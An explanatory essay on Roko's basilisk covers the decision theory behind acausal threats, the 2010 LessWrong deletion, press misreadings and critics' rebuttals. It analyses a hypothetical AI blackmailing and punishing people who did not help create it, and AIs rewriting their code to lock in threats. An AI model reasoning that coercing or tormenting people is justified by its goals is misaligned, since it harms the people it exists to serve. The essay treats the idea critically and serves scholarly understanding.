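Here *S* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 20% of the best achievable value, so their product is 16%. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would raise the product to 20%, and so would raising *F* from 20% to 25%. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill judges that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as work on survival. He considers flourishing the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on.

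The series still leaves out part of what worries people about suffering risks. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a model by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. If one factor is close to zero, most of the value disappears, which shows how a civilisation could do almost everything right and still waste its potential. But the product can never be negative, so the model cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because multiplying two of them would give a positive result. A model of suffering risks needs to subtract the bad from the good.

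Forethought's criticism of maxipok raises a similar issue. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

(change in *P*) × *K* + (new *P*) × (change in *K*)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the value of a future that avoids one. In Forethought's example, governments consider forming a powerful world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. Doing so would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but the loss of diversity and freedom would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. If *K* starts at 1, the effect is

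(0.01 × 1) + (1 × −0.05) = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

The formula measures value relative to a future in which catastrophe is certain, so it doesn't count changes that make the catastrophe less terrible. Daniel's 1,000-year shutdown would score zero, because it would affect neither the chance of avoiding catastrophe nor the value of the futures that avoid one. To include it, the formula would need a third part for how bad catastrophes are when they happen. Elsewhere in the same article, Forethought acknowledges that the best action could be to make some very bad futures less bad.

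In practice, the two approaches overlap a lot. Forethought recommends delaying or improving decisions that could become permanent. For example, governments could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, and treaties on the rights of digital minds could require periodic renewal. Both measures would give people time to notice a mistake before it spread to other stars. Forethought also wants to prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. That would make a lasting dictatorship less likely, but it might also leave several powerful AIs able to threaten one another.

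Organisations that specialise in suffering risks have tended to concentrate on the worst outcomes. In his 2023 guide, DiGiovanni described technical work on preventing conflict between AIs as a focus of the Center on Long-Term Risk. This work includes designing bargaining methods that AIs would have reason to adopt, and finding ways for AIs to share information so that misjudgements don't lead them to fight. The 2026 experiments with surrogate goals are part of this research.

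The Center for Reducing Suffering, as DiGiovanni described it, works more on values and institutions. It has developed suffering-focused ethics and studied political reforms that would encourage compromise, which could help a minority of voters win protections for beings that cannot vote. DiGiovanni warns that promoting suffering-focused ethics could backfire if it persuaded people to do whatever they thought would reduce suffering most, despite their limited ability to predict the consequences. He recommends encouraging moral reflection in ways that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagreed about how much suffering matters.

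## What Roko's post argued and how it is usually summarised

*Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025), an article for the science news site IFLScience, gives a typical press summary. In Felton's version, the AI has surpassed humanity but still acts in humanity's interests, and it may punish those who knew about it and did not help. People who never heard of it have less to fear, so reading about the idea leaves a person worse off. The name comes from the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills people who look it in the eye. Felton also quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar, who describes the AI recreating a person as a simulation in order to torture it for eternity.

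Felton thinks it is "a little silly" to worry about this literally. He tells the story more carefully than many, explaining that the AI is supposed to be benevolent and quoting the central passage of Roko's post. But he says little about how an AI could influence people who lived before it existed, and nothing about what Roko thought should follow from the argument. Most retellings give the opposite of Roko's conclusion.

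### Playing against a copy of yourself

The argument depends on an unusual view of rational choice, which is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You each get $10 | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
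| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets $0 | You each get $1 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best causal effects. Its choice does not affect the other player's, so it takes the other player's choice as given. Defecting earns it $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, so two such agents get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by both cooperating.

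If the other player is an exact copy of you in the same situation, the copy will choose whatever you choose. You can't end up with $15 or with nothing, because those outcomes require the two of you to choose differently. The only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each, so it seems obvious that you should cooperate. A causal decision theorist still defects, reasoning that your choice does not cause the copy's.

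Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) partly to deal with such cases. Under TDT, as Felton reports it, an agent should choose as though it were determining the result of the abstract computation it carries out. You and your copy carry out the same computation, so if its result is "cooperate", you both cooperate. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the best policy, a plan for what to do in every situation it might face, and sticks to it. This also allows copies to cooperate.

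Under either theory, an agent should cooperate only if both players reason in this way and each knows that the other does. The theories are also unfinished. *Roko's basilisk*, an article hostile to LessWrong on the sceptics' wiki RationalWiki, points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT puts off stating the theory formally.

Exact copies are an extreme case. Caspar Oesterheld describes a more general view, held by some decision theorists, that people should cooperate with any opponent who is similar enough to them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. To see how similar is similar enough, suppose that the two players make the same choice with probability *p*. The average payoffs are then

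cooperating: 10*p*

defecting: *p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 14*p*

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if *p* is greater than 62.5%. A causal decision theorist would reject this calculation too, because it treats a correlation between the two choices as if one caused the other.

If the calculation is sound, the players don't need to meet or even live at the same time. Oesterheld applies the idea to civilisations too far away ever to exchange signals with Earth. He argues that if people here take those civilisations' values into account, some of those civilisations are more likely to do the same for us. Writers on LessWrong call such arrangements acausal trade. Roko's post concerned a counterpart in which one party uses the connection to make a threat.

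### Alice and Bob

Newcomb's problem, another standard puzzle, adds a gap in time. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the contents are already fixed, and almost always leaves with $1,000. Someone who follows TDT takes only the opaque box and almost always gets the million. They give up the $1,000 because Omega filled the opaque box on the prediction that they would.

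In Roko's argument, the AI (Bob) is in the position of the person choosing boxes, and a person alive today (Alice) is in Omega's. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows his source code exactly and is certain he will exist. His code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not.

Suppose the money is worth 100 units to Bob and he would lose 5 by punishing Alice. If he follows causal decision theory, he will never punish her, because by the time he exists she has either paid or not, and punishing her cannot change that. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money and Bob gets nothing.

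If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he may reason differently. Alice predicts what he will do by working through his code, so she is in effect running a copy of his decision procedure in her head. If the procedure's output is "punish people who did not pay", her copy has the same output, and she pays to avoid the punishment. Bob gets 100 units without spending the 5, so his threat has worked even though he sent no message and did not exist when she paid.

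This is an acausal threat. The example assumes that Alice knows far more about a future AI than any living person does, and that she gives in to a threat she could have ignored. Critics of the basilisk dispute both assumptions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Roko's post described an AI that LessWrong readers might have wanted to build. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aimed to make sure that the first superintelligence would be "friendly", meaning that it would preserve what humans value.

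Human values are hard to write down because people disagree, overlook things and change their minds. If someone had given a powerful AI the moral beliefs of 1700, it might have made slavery permanent. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. "Extrapolated" refers to predicting what people would come to want, and "coherent" refers to the wishes they would then agree on. An AI with this goal could adapt to moral progress instead of preventing it.

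CEV was an outline, not a design. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky described it as obsolete as early as 2004, but people were still discussing it as a plan for friendly AI in 2010. Nobody had settled how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, and the wrong method could be disastrous. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, gives an example in which representatives of all humanity bargain over the future. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if all the others would create a heaven, the value of failing to agree is

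(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would accept almost any deal, and the 1% could take control of the future. The commenter thinks trying to implement CEV probably wasn't a good move for humans anyway.

Roko worried instead that an AI might treat some people terribly because it cared about everyone, even if no one had cruel wishes.

### The argument of the post

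In July 2010, Roko was a prolific and respected LessWrong user interning at the Singularity Institute. On 22 July, he published a post about the difficulty of giving everything to the cause without neglecting the people you love. He wrote that some of the institute's donors had partners who threatened to leave them over how much they gave away. The next day he published a follow-up, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the basilisk.

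Others had thought about acausal threats before Roko. Stuart Armstrong had written about "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong in March of that year, after Yudkowsky described it at a workshop. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later said that he had discussed some of his work with Roko, and that Roko's post was based on garbled versions of it.

Roko described an "ominous possibility" that would arise if the development of superintelligence went well. The resulting AI might have committed itself to punishing all potential donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. The threat would encourage people to give more, making a good outcome more likely. He thought CEV might lead to this if the AI reasoned acausally.

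The post was dense and full of LessWrong jargon, and Roko didn't set the argument out step by step. It needs at least six premises:

1. An AI with this goal and this way of reasoning will exist, or at least is likely enough to take seriously.
2. It would want to have existed sooner.
3. It can commit itself to punishing people who did not help.
4. People alive now can predict that it will do so.
5. It can punish those people, or copies of them.
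6. People who have heard the argument are the most exposed.

The second premise follows from the AI's benevolence. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a friendly superintelligence might have saved most of them, so one that arrived a week earlier could have saved about a million more. By a crude utilitarian calculation, saving that many lives might justify tormenting a few thousand donors if the prospect of torment made the others give more. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but he thought it was the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

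The third premise sounds impossible because an AI that does not exist yet cannot bind itself to anything, but the decision theory is supposed to solve this problem. An AI that follows UDT acts on whichever policy is best overall, including the policy's influence on people who predicted it. It would only have to be the kind of agent that people in 2010 could expect to punish them later, even if it had made no promise to do so.

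The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise. People have to predict what a superintelligence would do to them in particular circumstances, not just suspect that one is coming, and their prediction has to depend on the AI's decision. If they would have had the same fear whatever the AI really does, the AI gains nothing by doing what they fear.

The fifth premise is simple for donors who are still alive when the AI arrives. For anyone who has died, the AI would have to reconstruct a copy from whatever information about them survived. RationalWiki claims that the threat is then meaningless unless you regard the copy as yourself, as Yudkowsky thinks you should. This seems too strong, since you might give in to protect a copy you regarded as someone else, just as you might pay a ransom for a stranger. But the threat is more frightening to people who expect to be the copy.

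The last premise makes the argument a "basilisk". Someone who has never thought about future AI cannot respond to its threats, so the AI has no reason to punish them. Roko drew the perverse conclusion that a world with a friendly AI might be full of fun for people who had ignored existential risk, but a "living hell" for many who had tried to reduce it, perhaps the less generous half. Giving more to escape punishment would not necessarily help. Roko thought someone who reasoned this way would be an even more attractive target, presumably because they had shown that threats could influence them.

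Roko did offer donors a way out, which explains the post's strange title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so if you buy a lottery ticket, you win in some branch. Roko suggested that firmly committing to donate any winnings would count as keeping your side of the bargain with the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

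It is not clear why the AI would settle for this. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so buying a ticket produces a smaller average donation across all the branches than giving the money away directly. If a lottery returns half its takings as prizes, a $2 ticket produces an average donation of $1. Few retellings mention the trick, and it doesn't make the rest of the argument more plausible, but it does show that Roko was writing for people who already gave money to reduce existential risk and already took many-worlds and acausal trade seriously.

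### What Roko wanted people to do

In most popular versions, the moral is that people should help build the AI. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes a writer for Outer Places who claimed that Roko wanted everyone to work at appeasing an omnipotent AI, and one for Business Insider who concluded that "You better help the robots make the world a better place". The same version appears in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, where a programmer decides to work on an AI project because he expects "our digital overlords" to punish those who did not help.

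Bensinger shows that Roko argued against building an AI of this kind. Roko claimed that *if* people built one, it would torture those who had not given enough, and he took this as a reason not to build it. The confusion is between this conditional claim and a different argument that uses it, which adds that the AI is certain to be built and concludes that everyone should start giving.

The clearest evidence is in the comments on the original post. A user named Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce a bloodthirsty mob storming the gates of the Singularity Institute rather than donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He added that the proposed goal for friendly AI should change from CEV to something that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were reducing existential risk.

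So Roko objected to one proposed goal for friendly AI, not to friendly AI in general, and he hoped that a different goal would avoid the problem. He stated this conclusion most clearly in the comments, whereas the post offered donors the lottery trick. Someone who had read only the post might reasonably have thought that it was about how to satisfy the AI, which helps explain why the popular version gets his view wrong.

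| | Usual summary | Roko's post and comments |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | All-powerful and often vengeful | Benevolent, with the goal of doing what humanity would want on reflection |
| Who is in danger | Anyone who has heard of the AI | Potential donors who knew about existential risks |
| Their offence | They did not help to create the AI | They gave less than all their disposable income to reducing existential risk |
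| What to do | Help to create the AI | Use the lottery trick, and don't build an AI with this goal |

The difference matters for LessWrong's reputation as well as for the logic. A community that used threats of torture to raise money would be practising a kind of extortion, while a forum where somebody once posted a bad argument would be unremarkable. Bensinger complains that RationalWiki and others described the basilisk as an argument people use to solicit donations, but never gave an example of anyone doing so. Other publications then repeated the claim. A 2021 version of the RationalWiki article still opens by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain or lose, and describes it as a reason to support AI development financially. Much further down, it acknowledges that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw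 in CEV.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied furiously the same day. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because doing so was the only thing that could give them a motive to follow through. He also wrote that an obvious solution was to accept mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough detail to be in danger, and was not sure that he knew enough himself.

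According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all discussion of it within four hours. In the notice that replaced it, he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned the topic from the site.

Roko left LessWrong and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas" and had never found the link that first got him thinking about advanced AI. He put the probability of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

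The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators removed comments that mentioned the basilisk, and some users began writing about it in code. Others were angry about the censorship. One of them explained in *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours* that he had publicly committed to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever a moderator censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky then censored a post, and the user claimed to have carried out his threat 20 minutes later. RationalWiki reports that he did so by emailing right-wing bloggers, hoping to make some harmful regulation slightly more likely.

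An increase of 0.0001 percentage points is one chance in a million. With about 7 billion people alive at the time, that would mean 7,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The figure was only the user's guess, and a few emails to bloggers may have had no effect. But the episode was a small, real example of the kind of bargaining the basilisk involves. Someone committed himself in advance to doing harm, his target refused to give in, and he followed through even though doing so could no longer change the decision he was protesting.

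### Why Yudkowsky deleted it

Many people took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He has since denied this several times. In an explanation on Reddit, which Bensinger quotes, he wrote that he had been shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had immediately posted it publicly online. He had thought it obvious that an AI based on CEV would never carry out such torture, but he worried that someone might repair the argument or that a more dangerous variant might exist.

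Yudkowsky was treating the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can cause harm by being known or spread. Instructions for making a deadly virus are one example, because a few readers might use them against everyone else. The basilisk would be unusual in harming the person who learns about it. Science fiction had used the word "basilisk" in this sense before Roko's post. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that kills anyone who sees it, and vandals paint it on walls. Yudkowsky pointed out that those vandals are the villains of the story.

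He reasoned that nobody would benefit from reading about the basilisk, so even a very small chance of harm justified removing the post. This reasoning does not require Roko's argument to be plausible, but it does assume that discussing the post had no value. That is doubtful, because Roko had raised an objection to a plan for superintelligence that people were considering at the time. If the objection had been sound, the people working on that plan would have needed to hear it.

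Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 mostly support his later account. He already doubted that anyone could put themselves in real danger, and he wrote in his deletion notice that he hoped the whole thing was false. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers who saw only that sentence, or only the capital letters, had some reason to conclude that he found the threat credible. He has admitted failing to make clear that he did not think Roko was right.

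If the ban was meant to keep people from learning about the basilisk, it failed. Deleting the post so publicly drew more attention to it, as often happens when someone tries to suppress information online. Yudkowsky soon recognised this. He wrote that he should have said nothing in public and sent Roko a private message asking him to take the post down. Bostrom gives similar advice in his work on information hazards, noting that the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

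The deletion may also have made things worse for the people it was meant to protect, because readers who were already frightened could no longer find the rebuttals on LessWrong. According to RationalWiki, the comments on the original post contained extensive refutations, and many of the discussions that moderators later removed were full of counterarguments.

### How outsiders heard about it

For a while, LessWrong users called the deleted post "the Forbidden Post". The user jimrandomh had compared it to Langford's image in a comment on the original, and cousin_it first called it "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

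A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky and his followers deleted any post containing a particular evil idea because they thought knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The paragraph grew into a separate article, which was the main public source on the subject for several years. The ban prevented people who knew what Roko had written from correcting the article on LessWrong.

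The story reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when David Auerbach published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in *Slate*. He argued that anyone committed to timeless decision theory would make the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, and that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the necessary assumptions. He did not claim that the basilisk was likely to exist. He also repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objects that Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed the argument.

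Later that year, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a strip about AI, and Yudkowsky wrote a long reply on the comic's Reddit forum. LessWrong users reported in *Todays xkcd* that the forum's moderators removed his comment and most of the replies under a rule against being antagonistic. The moderators later restored his comment.

By the time LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015 and published its own explanation of the affair, the popular version was well established. Ten years later, Felton's article still featured Yudkowsky's outburst and the ban prominently. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* describes the basilisk as an "unhinged" belief that comes from Yudkowsky's website. The argument did first appear there, but a reader could easily infer that Yudkowsky believes it, and critics of his warnings about AI have found this version useful.

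### Believers and distress

The idea did upset some people. Roko wrote in the post that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been so worried by it that they had "terrible nightmares". Felton attributes this statement to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky was quoting Roko before replying to him. Roko himself later expressed regret. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their separate article because distressed LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong would not discuss.

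The best figures come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. RationalWiki reproduces the results.

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No anxiety | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| Some, but only as part of a general tendency to worry | 189 | 11.8% |
| Some, without that qualification | 142 | 8.8% |

About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety at some point, and fewer than one in ten thought it was more than their usual tendency to worry. People chose whether to take part, so these shares may not be accurate for the whole community. The question also covered everything from a moment's unease to lasting distress.

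People can also be anxious about the basilisk without believing in it, just as they can lie awake after a horror film without thinking the monster exists. RationalWiki itself says that some of the people who suffered most were fairly sure the idea was silly. In 2010, several LessWrong users who had read the post said they considered it dangerous to spread, but they may not have believed the AI would punish them. They could have been worried about the post's effect on vulnerable readers, or simply have trusted Yudkowsky's judgement.

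There is much less evidence that people actually believed the argument. Michael Anissimov, a former MIRI advocacy director who had left by then, came about as close to endorsing it as any named person when he wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously. Bensinger says that the other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points. RationalWiki describes complaints from commenters who thought that reading the post had put them at greater risk, but it also mentions the many refutations, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

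Other claims have little evidence to support them. Wikipedia once included the claim that reading about the basilisk had caused "nervous breakdowns", which LessWrong users questioned in 2021. Such stories may come from Roko's report of nightmares and Yudkowsky's mention of psychological damage, but neither described a breakdown. The claim that the LessWrong community believed in the basilisk rests mainly on the ban, but the ban was Yudkowsky's own decision and he gave a different reason for it.

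## Why critics reject the basilisk

Most people who have examined Roko's argument reject it, but for different reasons, some much better than others. The argument needs all of its premises, so one sound objection defeats it. However, a defender can often rescue it by changing a detail, such as making the AI indifferent to humanity instead of benevolent. Yudkowsky was worried about variants like this when he deleted the post. The most useful objections therefore also work against the variants.

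### Punishing people for the past

By the time the AI exists, everyone who read Roko's post in 2010 will have either helped create it or not. Torturing those who did not would use resources and would not make the AI arrive any earlier. Yudkowsky, who set out his objections on Reddit in 2014, called this the most blatant obstacle. His objection is to the premise that the AI can commit to punishing people.

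The objection is decisive for an AI that follows causal decision theory, because punishing people cannot change choices they have already made. Such an AI might rewrite its own code so that it had to carry out its threats, but this would only influence people who had not yet chosen whether to help build it. People who read Roko's post in 2010 would have made that choice long before the AI existed.

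A defender can reply that it sometimes makes sense to be the kind of agent that carries out pointless threats. A country gains nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack has destroyed it, but its enemies may hold back only because they expect it to retaliate. Similarly, an AI that follows updateless decision theory chooses a whole policy, and it may accept the drawbacks of punishing some people if the same policy made others help. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this reply has some force, pointing out that most arguments against the idea that rational agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma also count against this objection to the basilisk.

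The reply works only if the policy influenced someone. A country with nuclear weapons can announce its policy and let its enemies watch it test missiles. An AI that does not exist yet can do neither, so people would have to work out its policy for themselves.

### Predicting the AI's real policy

Someone who read Roko's post in 2010 could not tell whether a future AI would actually punish people who did not help it. That reader would be equally frightened, and donate the same amount, in either case. Torturing people would therefore take effort without bringing the AI any more donations.

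Yudkowsky's main objection in 2014 challenged the premise that people alive now can predict what the AI will do. He argued that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe its threat than carry it out, and compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the AI defects by not torturing anyone. To rule out that defection, a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even if they tried. He also mentioned other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around this one, so nobody can judge how good they are.

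One could reply that a prediction can matter without being perfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, and argue that even at that accuracy the AI should take account of the link between its choice and their prediction. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the programmers in the first example know the AI's inner workings intimately, while Roko's readers had no AI to inspect because nobody had built it.

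A better reply is that people might predict the AI from general principles. You can predict how a perfect chess player would finish a simple endgame without knowing anything else about the player. If ideal reasoning required an AI to punish people, anyone who worked this out correctly would have a belief that depended on what such an AI would do.

Nobody has a complete theory of ideal reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents one of the most developed logical decision theories, in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. To answer, the agent needs a map of everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions. The paper assumes the agent already has this map and calls working it out from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory. The AI would need such a map to tell whether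 a frightened reader in 2010 had actually predicted its behavior or had only read a blog post about it.

### When the threat would pay

A small model makes it easier to see what the basilisk requires. It is only an illustration, and none of the numbers are estimates.

- *q* is the chance that a person's belief tracks the AI's real policy, so that they expect punishment only if the AI would really punish them.
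- *r* is the chance that someone who expects punishment gives in.
- *V* is what the AI gains from the person's help.
- *c* is what it costs the AI to punish someone.

Assume that people whose beliefs do not track the policy don't help. The policy then wins the AI some help with probability *q* × *r*, and the rest of the time the AI has to pay for a punishment. An AI that never punishes anyone gains and loses nothing. The threat therefore pays only if

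*q* · *r* · *V* > (1 − *q* · *r*) · *c*

In the earlier example, Alice's money was worth 100 units to Bob, and he would have lost 5 units by punishing her. The following table keeps that loss at 5 and changes the other numbers.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | *V* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice knows Bob's code and usually gives in | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.5 | +89.5 |
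| Alice has only a vague idea of what Bob will do | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| Alice's belief has nothing to do with Bob's policy | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Alice never gives in | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| The link is extremely weak, but her help is worth a fortune | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5.0 | +5.0 |

The threat is worthwhile when *q* × *r* is greater than *c* ÷ (*V* + *c*). If *c* is 5, that threshold is 1 in 21 when *V* is 100 and about 1 in 200,000 when *V* is a million. A large enough *V* can therefore always make the threat worthwhile if *q* and *r* are both above zero, but if either is zero, the threat fails however much the AI wants help.

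Relying only on the difficulty of predicting the AI is a problem, because Roko's AI might value help enormously. If someone's donation brought the AI forward by one second, saving the 10^14 potential lives in Bostrom's estimate, and punishing them was as bad as losing five lives, the AI would gain from the threat even if *q* × *r* were 1 in 10 trillion. It's hard to be certain that *q* is exactly zero, though this is plausible for people who know nothing about the AI's design. Two other objections remain strong when the stakes are this high. One is that people can refuse to give in, which makes *r* zero. The other is that rival AIs might have equally strong reasons to make the opposite threat.

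### Refusing to give in

Roko's argument works only if at least some people would give in, but his premises leave this out. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a story about a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

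If the AI follows causal decision theory, it will pay, because once the virus is out, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

The example also counts against David Auerbach's claim in *Slate* that people make the basilisk's blackmail more likely by committing to timeless decision theory. The AI blackmailed in the example follows the standard decision theory. A person can give in to a threat without holding an unusual decision theory, and choosing policies instead of single acts is a way to avoid being threatened.

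But evidential decision theory, another alternative to causal decision theory, is vulnerable to blackmail. It recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Like the logical decision theories, it recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's stories, the trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts what the AI would do if asked for $100 million. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

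When the request arrives, paying would be good news, since it would mean that there was no scandal. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Its average loss is

(0.996 × $100 million) + (0.004 × $150 million) = $100.2 million

An AI that refuses loses only $600,000 on average (0.004 × $150 million). *Functional Decision Theory* gives a similar example about a house that may have termites, in which both a causal and a functional decision theorist refuse to pay.

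In 2010, Yudkowsky advised ignoring acausal blackmail but accepting trades that benefit both sides. To follow this advice, an agent has to tell the two apart. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as a plan to do something harmful that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. Torturing people who did not donate clearly fits this description. Other cases are harder because the agent has to know what the other side would have done if the agent could not respond to it.

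*Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, points out that someone can accept every other premise and still escape by committing not to let the basilisk affect their choices. People can't rewrite their own minds, so a frightened person might break this commitment, but only if fear led them to do something the AI wants. The LessWrong survey found some anxiety about the basilisk but did not show that anyone had donated more as a result.

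### Commitment races

If people benefit from being known never to give in to threats, those who make threats may also benefit from being known never to back down. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the result in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws their steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. But if both do this at the same moment, neither can swerve and both die.

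Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to any threat they believe. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. Who counts as first depends on what the agents have learned about each other rather than on clock time, since an agent that learns of a commitment will adapt to it. This pushes agents to make permanent commitments after very little thought.

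In his example, two AIs each decide early on to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently, because they use different mathematical standards for a fair bargain. Suppose, for instance, that the AIs have to share $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first AI receives $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, their demands total $11.67. Each thinks the other is a bully, and they go to war.

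People seldom get into fights like this, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs might do so more easily, because they could make a commitment permanent by changing their code. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain this is a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

Yudkowsky replied that such races only happen between agents who would behave like idiots when they met someone who seemed committed. His example is a version of the Ultimatum game, in which two players get $10 if they agree on how to split it and nothing otherwise. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better by asking for $5.

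The same rule works for larger demands:

| The other player demands | Yudkowsky accepts | The other player's average | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 83.3% of the time | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $8 | Just under 62.5% of the time | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| $9 | Just under 55.6% of the time | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

This is better than always refusing an unfair demand, which would leave him with nothing. Players also lose less when they honestly disagree about what is fair, because they usually still reach a deal. It doesn't matter who committed first, since he would respond to a demand for $6 the same way however it came about.

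If Alice used this method against Bob's threat, she would give in just rarely enough that he would not gain by making it. If she knew his policy perfectly, she would give in less than 1 time in 21 when her money is worth 100 units to him, and less than 1 time in 200,000 when it is worth a million. For stakes as high as those in Roko's story, the method is practically the same as always refusing.

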